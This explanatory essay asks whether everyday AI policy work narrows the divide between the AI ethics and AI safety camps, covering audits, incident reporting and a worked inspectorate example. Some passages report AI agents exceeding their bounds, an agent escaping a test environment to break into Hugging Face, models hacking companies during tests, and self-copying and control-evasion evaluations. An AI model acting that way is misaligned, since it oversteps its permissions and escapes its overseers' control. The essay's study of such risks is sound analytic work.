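# Does everyday AI policy work dissolve the divide between AI ethics and AI safety?

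## The two camps and the claim that policy work brings them together

Journalists and researchers often sort people who work on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into two camps. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics camp give priority to harms from AI already in use: hiring software that discriminates, mass surveillance, poor conditions for the workers who label training data, and the lack of recourse for people wrongly refused a loan by a machine. Those in the AI safety camp give priority to severe harms from highly capable AI, chiefly its misuse for mass killing and the loss of human control over it. Both camps want governments to regulate AI, but they have quarrelled for years over which harms should come first.

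Some writers on AI policy hold that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety fades when people have to draft rules, write standards or run public institutes, because members of both camps then use the same practical tools. Critics of the safety camp give reasons to expect the opposite.

### Roots, people and organisations

The two camps have different academic origins. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the ethics camp to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. They trace the safety camp to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, which concern how to keep a machine doing what its operator wants. Many of the safety camp's current members came to it through effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing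 the most good with available resources, and longtermism, loosely the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, is the best-known figure of the ethics camp. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when, according to TIME, she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The AI Now Institute is another typical organisation of the camp. The coverage on its *Press* page gives a fair idea of the camp's subjects, which include data centres, nurses who get their shifts through an app, and the concentration of power in a few technology firms.

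On the safety side, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide of September 2026, names Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who used to work at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo co-wrote a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction by the mid-2030s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. According to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, most people who now give such warnings come from academia, AI companies, or both. The ethics camp objects to their closeness to the companies, among other things.

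### The pause letter of 2023

A past quarrel did much to establish the two-camp picture in the public mind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk.

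Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does. According to Bristow and colleagues, they argued that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already causing. Their criticism drew on older grievances in the ethics camp, whose members thought the safety camp took the companies' hype at face value, drew its members from a narrow and privileged group, and pulled money and attention away from people whom AI systems were hurting. Safety researchers compared work on present harms alone to moving deck chairs on the Titanic, and said their critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without arguing against it.

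Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, made a pointed version of the ethics camp's objection, which Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe already face threats to their existence, and that AI systems add to them. In her view, waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the earlier threats did not matter until then. Her objection is about whose harm counts, so a person could accept every forecast the safety camp makes and still agree with her.

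Circumstances have changed since then much more than Gebru's position has. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for a slower pace, after a researcher resigned and AI agents exceeded their permitted bounds in several incidents. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, Gebru called the claims of existential risk overblown. She sees regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In her view, technology leaders are lobbying to police themselves to escape liability under existing laws.

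### Why many people reject the two-camp picture

Bristow and colleagues describe the binary mainly to challenge it, starting with its labels. They say "near term" doesn't fit bias and inequality, which will be with us for the foreseeable future, nor does "long term" fit failures of control that could do serious damage within a decade. Reserving the word "safety" for human extinction also implies that biased software used by the police is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

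They then point to the many questions on which people's answers don't fall into two sets, such as whether AI will soon do most of the economically useful work that humans do, whether freely downloadable models pose a significant risk, and whether talk of extinction serves the companies. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and whole groups (open-source developers, security professionals, regulators) belong to neither camp. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one such combination in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species, and they reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts.

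Two differences remain after this critique. The safety camp generally expects continued progress to produce autonomous agents nobody can control, while the ethics camp thinks the probability of that is close to zero for the foreseeable future. The camps also weigh interests differently. Safety researchers lean utilitarian and try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Bristow and colleagues argue that the camps still overlap substantially, since both want strong regulation, support many of the same proposals, and believe that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously.

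Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps, even if mistaken, affects how far people trust each other and work together. Press guides from September 2026 give mixed evidence that this picture is still current. The NPR guide warns against imagining two sides, yet it lists "safetyists" and AI ethics as separate factions, with different harms and different spokespeople. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts executives by whether they want to slow down or speed up, and politicians by whether they want to regulate. Someone concerned about discriminatory hiring software has no obvious place on either scale. Such guides mostly record which labels journalists think their readers need, so they are weak evidence about how people in the field treat one another. They do suggest that the loudest dispute of 2026 is between people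 who would restrain AI development and people who would not, and that the older quarrel between ethics and safety continues within the first group.

### The case that practical work brings the camps together

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, made the most detailed case for convergence. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and they published the essay in *Lawfare* in August 2024. They argued that feuding between "doomers" and "ethicists" was clearing the field for industry lobbyists, and they listed policies that each side could want for its own reasons:

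- more AI expertise, pay and staff in government
- better science for measuring what AI systems can do and how they fail
- independent auditors, perhaps under a public body like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate
- disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management by the developers of high-stakes systems
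- clear liability for developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI

The reasoning behind such a list is simple, and it goes well beyond a plea for good manners. "Discrimination" and "extinction" are reasons for having a law, and neither tells a company what to do on Monday. A drafter has to specify who must do what, who checks, what the checker may see, and who pays if something goes wrong. Any regulator needs staff who understand the technology, whichever harm it fears. Any test needs a reliable measure. An inspector who depends on the company's own account of its product is in a bad position whether the product is a hiring tool or a model that could help someone make a weapon. So people who start from different harms end up asking for much the same duties, and they need not settle their differences first. (Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorized agreement: agreement on a rule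 among people who disagree about the reasons for it.)

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, another 2024 essay, written by a member of the safety camp, says that concrete proposals often win "unified support". Its examples are the EU's AI Act and the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also says that everyone except the technology companies agrees on mandatory evaluations and standards.

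Both essays were appeals for an alliance, and they are stronger as arguments than as evidence. The Transformer essay claims that both communities support the two measures but does not document that support. Arnold and Toner are more careful, claiming only that their policies could appeal to both sides and stating that their list is not a full agenda for governing AI.

### The case that practical work drives them apart

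A legislature that agrees to require independent audits of risky AI systems must still decide which systems and which risks the audits will cover. If the law covers software for hiring, lending and housing, auditors need data on how the software's decisions affect different groups of people, and a great many employers, banks and software vendors must comply. If it covers the most capable general-purpose models, auditors need to find out whether a model helps a user make a pathogen or escapes its operators' control, and only a handful of companies must comply. The same paragraph on auditors' independence might serve for both audits, but they need different experts, and a regulator with money for only one has to choose between them.

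On this view, the convergence thesis is backwards, because people agree on audits in the abstract and disagree once someone has to specify the details. Whittaker's question about whose harm counts then becomes a matter of definitions, thresholds and budgets rather than tone. A law that defines harm by a very high number of deaths leaves out the applicant whom a machine rejected for her disability, however good the law's reporting rules are. The ethics camp still presses this point. In its summary of an October 2026 *New York Times* round table on AI rules, AI Now credits its senior director, Kate Brennan, with pulling the discussion away from "abstract risk" and towards "very real harms".

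Arnold and Toner would require disclosure for AI systems "that affect people's rights or safety", including frontier models. Both camps can agree to this wording because it covers systems that affect either one. The difficulty is that it leaves open which systems a legislature should cover if it will not cover them all.

A legislature can address both camps' concerns, in one law or in two. Whether this avoids conflict depends largely on how scarce money, staff and political attention are. The camps disagree about that too, and members of the safety camp have disputed that their cause takes resources from the other. The case for expecting conflict is weaker if the two causes can grow together, since prioritizing some harms would then take little away from work on others. But if the causes compete for the same few hearings and inspectors, practical work will worsen the existing dispute.

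### Four levels of convergence

"Bringing the camps together" can mean at least four things, and each can happen without the others. In the table below, a policy tool is a mechanism in a rule for changing behaviour, such as an audit, an incident report, a licence or a right to sue.

| Level | Example of agreement | What would count as the divide dissolving |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Both camps support independent audits. | Both support the same clause after the drafter has filled in which systems and harms it covers. |
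| Priorities | Both would give a regulator's next ten posts to the same team. | When money or time runs short, a person's camp no longer predicts what that person gives up first. |
| Beliefs about risk | Both put similar odds on humans losing control of AI within ten years. | Estimates overlap so much that they no longer reveal a person's camp. |
| Alliances | A trade union and a group working on extinction risk lobby together for a bill. | Joint work outlasts a single bill, and each partner defends the other's demands. |

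The test for alliances is deliberately strict. Political scientists use the term "advocacy coalition" for organisations and officials that share core policy beliefs and act together over years, and a joint letter falls well short of that.

The gap in beliefs remained wide in September 2026. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker dismissed extinction as a risk and asked why the debate was not anchored to evidence. She fits awkwardly in the ethics camp, because she has co-founded an AI company and worries most about who gets access to the technology. Critics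 of the two-camp division would predict roughly this.

Some people in one camp do take up the other's concerns. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) in response to a week of public warnings from the heads of AI companies. The group's director, Evan Greer, refused to trust those leaders but accepted that their technology is dangerous, and called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights, "if not humanity itself". She wanted rules that address harm already done and prevent future harm. For the thesis to hold, policy work must be the cause of the convergence as well as its setting, but nothing in the statement suggests that drafting rules changed the group's mind.

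Unexpected alliances have also formed. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, alongside the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, both demanded tight restrictions on AI. They were allies of a sort but had not yet agreed on the means. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and China cut off from American AI. AI Now co-hosted a separate People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October with the media organisation More Perfect Union. Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke there about data centres and holding AI companies to account.

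## How people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about its reasons

The case for convergence relies on the fact that people who disagree about theories of justice routinely agree on laws such as speed limits. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, explained in the 1990s how this happens, and two AI policy researchers later proposed his idea as a basis for cooperation between the ethics and safety camps. Political scientists who study long policy disputes and sociologists who study how scientists work with outsiders have developed theories of similar cooperation, but these theories give reasons to expect something weaker than convergence.

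### Agreement in law

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that law is possible among people who disagree sharply about basic values because judges and officials usually agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper reasons. For example, people can support the same statute protecting endangered species because they think humans have obligations to nature, because they care about stable ecosystems, or because an obscure species might provide medicines. This is an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein explained that people reach such agreements by moving to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction.

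Sunstein's best worked example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to aim at deterrence, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein warns that people can also agree on a bad rule, and that the commission may have built old ignorance or prejudice into this one.

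He still thinks such agreements have virtues. Busy people can reach them, and nobody has to fight over first principles. They also make defeat easier to bear. When a court avoids grand theories, the losing side loses only that case and may still win another with the same ideas.

People can also agree on a broad phrase and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone favours racial equality, for example, but people disagree about affirmative action. According to Sunstein, legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by settling for words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what they meant. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he says that agreements on abstractions are crucial to making constitutions, and agreements on particular practices are crucial to living under them. A bill that tells an agency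 to deal with "serious AI risks" is an agreement on an abstraction, even though it looks practical. The claim that drafting brings the ethics and safety camps together depends on their agreeing on particulars.

Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, and legislatures work differently. Judges have to decide the case before them, so those with different theories can still agree on who wins. Legislators choose which problems to take up, may do nothing, and are free to argue about their deepest values in public. They find it easiest to agree when they only have to block something. The 99 US senators who voted against a moratorium on state AI regulation didn't have to define a harm to do so, and Jackson (2025) remarks in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* that they might have had 99 different reasons.

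### The proposal for AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed incompletely theorized agreements as a way for researchers with "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI to work together. These groups roughly match the ethics and safety camps, although Bristow and colleagues object to the labels. Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time.

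Stix and Maas name three sources of disagreement. Epistemic disagreements are about how probable a danger must be before anyone acts on it, and which arguments can establish that probability. For example, some researchers think the failures of today's AI systems show on a small scale how a far more capable system could escape control, while others think this extrapolation is unwarranted. Normative disagreements are about values. Pragmatic disagreements are about what policy work can achieve now, including whether today's harms will have lasting effects and whether today's rules will still matter once the technology has changed.

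Stix and Maas concentrate on the pragmatic disagreements, which they think people exaggerate. A researcher concerned with the distant future might ignore current problems because they expect far larger ones later. Stix and Maas reply that surveillance, job automation and military AI will probably become more disruptive as AI improves, and that a society in turmoil would be more vulnerable to advanced AI. Another researcher might think it too early to regulate systems nobody has built. Stix and Maas reply that few people hold this view firmly, and that policies may stay useful for longer than such people assume. They are less hopeful about settling how much uncertainty is acceptable. For such questions they recommend Sunstein's approach of suspending the dispute when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent.

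These replies address disagreements about timing fairly well, but they do much less to resolve disagreements about whose harm counts. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off can accept that surveillance also matters to the long-term future and still object to a law that spends most of its money on something else.

Stix and Maas suggest four policy areas in which the groups could cooperate:

- **Norms for publishing AI research.** One group is concerned about criminals and the abuse of vulnerable people, the other about the open development of very advanced systems.
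- **Military uses of AI.** Activists, lawyers and institutes from both sides had already worked together on this for years.
- **Public discourse.** Both groups have reason to combat AI-enabled disinformation.
- **Protection from surveillance and manipulation.** One group objects to the power these give companies and governments now. The other also fears "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

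They also recommend joint research into which policies work, for instance whether companies fix biased products after someone names them publicly. A summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) adds the question of how to align AI systems with the values of many different groups.

In most of these areas, both groups worry about the same system or conduct. A rule against AI disinformation covers the same software whatever reasons people have for supporting it, just as a ban on shooting a rare owl protects the owl for both the ecologist and the drug company. Many of the groups' other concerns don't overlap, such as the ethics group's concern about hiring software and the safety group's concern about models that could help make a pathogen.

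Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose may be brittle, because people who never examined their differences don't know where they will start to disagree. It is also a stopgap, and a hasty one could cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. A carelessly worded agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, instead of a certification scheme with specified tests. They call this outcome the "worst-of-both-worlds", since people stop discussing their differences and still get no usable policy.

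Their evidence that unity helps is weaker. They cite a public feud that they think reduced nanotechnology researchers' political influence in the early 2000s. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for genetic engineering, and the scientists whose campaign prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Three hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. The missile-defence scientists also succeeded partly because they agreed closely on concrete goals, and it is unclear whether the ethics and safety camps do.

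### Which beliefs change

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of policy disputes that last a decade or more. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s, mainly from American energy and environmental policy. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Weible divide a person's political beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are very general, such as views on how to rank liberty against equality or which groups' welfare comes first. People acquire most of them in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply such values to a whole policy field, and include views on how serious its problems are, what causes them, and whose welfare counts. Secondary beliefs are narrower, such as views on the detailed rules and budget of a single programme.

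Sabatier and Weible expect new information to change secondary beliefs much more readily than the other two, because a narrow question takes less evidence to settle and fewer people have to change their minds. In their example, people at Lake Tahoe are divided between developing land and preserving it, but both sides might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. That agreement would not change their views on development.

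The differences that Bristow and colleagues found between the AI camps belong mostly to the two upper levels. The camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which is a question about how serious a problem is, and about whether to put the greatest number or the worst-off first, which is a question about whose welfare counts. On this theory, drafting rules should help the camps agree on how often audits take place and how soon companies report incidents, but leave their priorities mostly unchanged.

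Budgets are a harder case. Sabatier and Weible count budget details within a programme as secondary, which suggests that people can bargain over them. But deciding which harms get the money also means deciding whose welfare counts. An argument over staffing may therefore be much harder to settle than its size suggests.

The theory also explains how a failed bargain could worsen relations. People remember defeats better than victories and filter new information through what they already believe. As a result, they tend to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, a tendency Sabatier and his colleagues call the "devil shift". After losing a budget fight, a safety researcher may conclude that the ethics camp never cared about preventing disasters, and an ethics researcher may conclude that the safety camp was working for the companies all along.

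Sabatier and Weible do allow for larger changes. A disaster or a change of government can shift power from one coalition to another. Long-standing opponents can also negotiate a settlement, and the conditions that favour one include:

- all parties find the status quo unacceptable
- much of the dispute is about facts, which researchers can help to resolve
- the parties have few other places to take their demands

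The camps meet the first condition fairly well, since both want stronger regulation. They meet the second only in part. How likely people are to lose control of AI is a factual question, but the camps disagree about what would count as evidence, and no experiment can decide whose welfare comes first. Whether they meet the third depends on the country. In the United States, a group unhappy with a federal bill can turn to a state legislature or a court, so it has less reason to compromise.

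Two studies have applied the framework to AI policy, but neither directly tests the ethics–safety divide. A conference paper that Müller-Perron co-wrote finds two coalitions in US policy under President Biden, "innovation regulationists", who want minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who want stricter controls. Dividing people by strictness would tend to group supporters of tough rules together whether they feared discrimination or extinction. This may describe the main fight accurately, but it can't show whether the stricter side is divided. Sabatier and Weible warn about this limitation. In California, recreational and commercial fishers united against marine protected areas, and researchers found a split between them only by also asking what they thought had caused the problem.

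The other study is a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026). It compares the beliefs that organisations expressed in the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the content of the AI Act four years later.

The framework may also fit AI policy less well than older fields. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) note that researchers know little about how people organise and reach agreement in a new policy field, probably because those people's beliefs about the issue have not yet settled. If so, people new to AI policy could still come to share priorities that a veteran of either camp would reject.

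### Cooperation around a shared object

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 1908. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment influences evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, patrons and university administrators, who had their own tasks and answered to different people. Star and Griesemer concluded that Grinnell and these groups could work together without consensus.

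Precise instructions and "boundary objects" made this possible. People could follow the instructions for collecting and describing specimens without sharing Grinnell's scientific interests. Boundary objects are things that several groups use and each understands in its own way, such as animal species and the terrain of California. Each has to be flexible enough to suit every group's needs and stable enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. Standardized forms are one of the paper's four types of boundary object.

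Inspection reports could work the same way. If each report records which system failed, what happened and who was hurt, an ethics researcher can search the reports for discrimination and a safety researcher for loss of control. They need to agree on what to record, but not on which reports matter most.

A vague phrase in a statute is a weaker candidate for a boundary object. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that people who borrowed the concept had mostly kept the idea that groups interpret the same object differently. The original account also covered the practical work people need the object for, and how they move between a loose shared version and more precise versions of their own. People can interpret "serious risk" in many ways, but that alone doesn't give them a way to work together. Star and Griesemer also distinguished boundary objects from other ways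 of handling conflict. *Boundary Objects*, an online article on the concept, lists these as imposing one group's view, coercion, silencing and fragmentation. A form with boxes only for deaths and property damage would impose one camp's view of harm on the other.

Researchers have recently applied the idea to the EU's AI regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), the AI system and the legal requirements are both boundary objects. Different people treat the same system as something to build, to assess legally or to manage. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) adds that agreeing to use a shared object isn't enough, because people in a sandbox also need tools for working out what it means. Both papers concern cooperation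 between professions. An engineer and a lawyer who read a rule differently may still want the same result, but this is less certain for people who disagree about which harms to prioritize.

### An invented example: 20 inspectors

Suppose a country is considering a bill to create an AI inspectorate with 20 inspectors, who could enter premises, demand records and test any AI system that poses "a serious risk to the public". Ethics groups campaign for the bill because job applicants can't find out why software rejected them. Safety groups campaign for it because nobody outside the AI companies can check whether a new model would help someone make a weapon. The bill passes without either camp accepting the other's reasons, much as Sunstein would expect. Both camps gain something, since the country had no inspectors before.

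The new director then has to decide what triggers an inspection. Ethics groups propose a certain number of complaints, or a large gap between the rates at which a system rejects men and women. Safety groups propose a threshold for the computing power used in training, or a test result showing that a model can evade its operators' controls. The law permits both kinds of trigger, and the director could adopt both if inspections cost nothing.

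But suppose inspecting a hiring tool takes two inspectors one month, and inspecting a frontier model takes five inspectors six months. One frontier inspection then takes as much labour as 15 hiring inspections. Each camp asks for 15 of the 20 posts.

| Division of the 20 posts | Hiring tools inspected per year | Frontier models inspected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics groups' plan: 15 for hiring tools, 5 for frontier models | 90 | 2 |
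| Even split | 60 | 4 |
| Safety groups' plan: 5 for hiring tools, 15 for frontier models | 30 | 6 |

A fixed budget does not have to end the agreement, since the camps could split the posts evenly. If the ethics groups will accept no fewer than *e* posts and the safety groups no fewer than *s*, a total of *N* posts can satisfy both only if *e* + *s* ≤ *N*. For example, 20 posts are enough if each camp needs at least 8, but not if each needs at least 15.

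A growing budget therefore helps if the camps care about the number of inspectors, but much less if they care about their share. If two camps each want three-quarters of the posts, they can't both get them, whether the inspectorate has 20 inspectors or 2,000. Whittaker's objection about whose harm counts is partly about share.

The director cannot fall back on past practice, as the Sentencing Commission could, because a new inspectorate has none. She could assign posts by a formula that looks neutral, but the two described here would each decide the dispute in favour of one camp. Assigning posts by reported harms would give nearly all of them to hiring tools, because a catastrophe that has not happened produces no reports. Assigning them by the worst possible death toll would give nearly all of them to frontier models.

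She could also leave the triggers vague and decide case by case. Both camps could then keep praising the inspectorate for years, at least until someone published its staffing figures. The survival of a vague agreement is therefore poor evidence that the camps have converged.

A binding definition could end the camps' agreement. Suppose parliament amends the law so that a "serious risk" means a risk of at least 100 deaths. The law would then no longer cover hiring software. Ethics groups that lose a court case can hope to win the next one, but this definition would decide all their future cases against them. They may then stop defending this inspectorate, even if they still believe in independent inspection. Parliament could avoid the break by listing both kinds of harm and funding a separate division for each, a form of compartmentalized coexistence. The camps would then have little reason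 to fight, mainly because they would no longer share much.

### What to expect from real policy work

If the mechanism works as in the example, actual AI policy should follow a recognisable pattern:

- Both camps will support a tool most readily when the text leaves its scope open or covers both kinds of harm, as some real audit and reporting duties may do. Support from one side will fall when drafters add a definition that leaves out its concerns.
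- The camps will find it easier to block a proposal together than to write one.
- Where there are many legislatures to choose from, each camp will tend to pursue its own bills. Where everyone has to use a single text, such as an EU code, they will bargain over its list of harms.
- A public institute will keep both camps' support more easily while it is growing. A cut, or a narrower mandate, will bring the dispute over priorities into the open.
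- People who have worked on policy together will agree more about tools than they did before, but will still rank the risks differently.

The theories differ most from a strong version of the convergence thesis on the last of these. That version holds that years of drafting should also bring people's priorities closer together. Sunstein leaves some room for this, since he thinks incompletely theorized agreements can allow disagreement to turn into consensus over time. Sabatier and Weible think this kind of learning may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. Unchanged priorities after a year or two of joint work would fit either view.

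A survey that found policy staff less divided than academic researchers would not show that policy work narrows the divide either, because people who dislike the quarrel may be more likely to take policy jobs. To find out whether the work changes anyone's priorities, researchers would have to question the same people before they started and again some years later.

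## Audits, incident reports and whistleblower rules that both camps have backed

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety publicly endorsed policies from the ethics camp in a one-page document, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. The Center is best known for a statement, published the same year, that called preventing extinction from AI a global priority.

The document backs three proposals, two of them from an AI Now policy brief on general-purpose AI. AI Now wanted developers to remain liable for harm, so that they could not use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to customers. It also wanted regulators to scrutinize a model throughout its development, including the choice of training data. The third proposal, human oversight of automated decisions, came from the EU's draft AI Act.

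The Center gave reasons from both camps for rules on training data. Such rules could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. They could also help prevent AI systems from pursuing goals their designers did not intend, and slow research that the Center considers dangerously fast. This is an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense, although AI Now did not co-sign the document.

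The AI Now Institute has asked for similar tools. In *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, it and other groups call for independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability, and new powers for regulators. They say dealing with today's harms lays the groundwork for dealing with later ones, but they want governments to start by enforcing existing laws.

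### Letting outsiders test AI systems

The ethics camp has audited commercial AI products for years. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis software. The software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Safety researchers took up outside testing because of a different worry. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

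Both kinds of tester need access to the product, which companies can revoke. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Other researchers responded by choosing safer topics or sharing results only with close contacts.

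The paper's 23 authors asked companies for two commitments:

- a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws
- a technical safe harbour, meaning a promise not to suspend those people's accounts

Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, so that companies don't choose their own critics. Or companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

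The harms that Longpre and colleagues list range from bias and hate speech to help with building weapons of mass destruction. Their proposal works for all these harms because a company can promise not to punish good-faith testers without deciding which flaws matter most. But the authors, who describe themselves as specialists in fields such as security, privacy, law and AI evaluation, don't divide neatly into two camps. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects catastrophic forecasts. The paper is therefore better evidence that testers share a practical grievance than that the camps have reconciled. It also concerns only models that companies have already released, whereas the safety camp particularly wants tests before release.

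Shayne Longpre and another large group of researchers followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report form and company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who send them. They also wanted a shared system for passing reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's.

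### What a bias audit and a frontier audit examine

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in 2023, gives a precise example of a bias audit. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and then an impact ratio:

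impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 250 men and 60 of 200 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. A long-standing federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but the employer has to publish the results.

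An auditor of a frontier model might try to get the model to help plan a biological attack, or check whether it can evade its operators' control. The auditor is looking for something that should almost never happen, so a comparison between men and women is no use, and failing to find the behavior proves little. If *n* independent attempts to produce a dangerous answer all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 1% after 300 attempts. Attackers can make many more attempts, and they may be more skilled than the auditor.

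| | Bias audit of a hiring tool | Safety audit of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | One tool, as employers use it | A general-purpose model, its safeguards, and the developer's safety plans |
| Main evidence | Records of which applicants the tool selected | Attempts to produce dangerous behaviour, and internal company documents |
| Yardstick | The gap between groups | A level of danger that nobody should exceed |
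| Best time to do it | Before use, then regularly, because applicants and jobs change | Before release, then after major changes to the model |
| Who has to comply | Many employers and software vendors | A handful of developers |

"Audit" therefore names two practices, even if the same rules on auditors' independence could govern both.

Current proposals in the US Congress mostly concern audits of frontier AI developers. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have outside auditors examine the largest frontier developers twice a year. In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains their later safety proposals. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are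 lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. California has also enacted rules for independent auditors of AI products.

Congressman Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks this area could move quickly. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, he names disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as ideas that large AI developers and safety advocates already support. This alliance differs from the one the convergence thesis describes. Someone like Gebru, who suspects AI companies of shaping regulation for their own benefit, might read the audit clause more carefully because those companies support it.

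### Incident reports and documentation

Both camps have also supported incident reporting. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects public accounts of harm, such as wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches. The safety camp wants developers to report dangerous failures to the government, including those that don't lead to disaster.

Two cases in July 2026 gave the safety camp concrete examples for its argument. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* how an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests.

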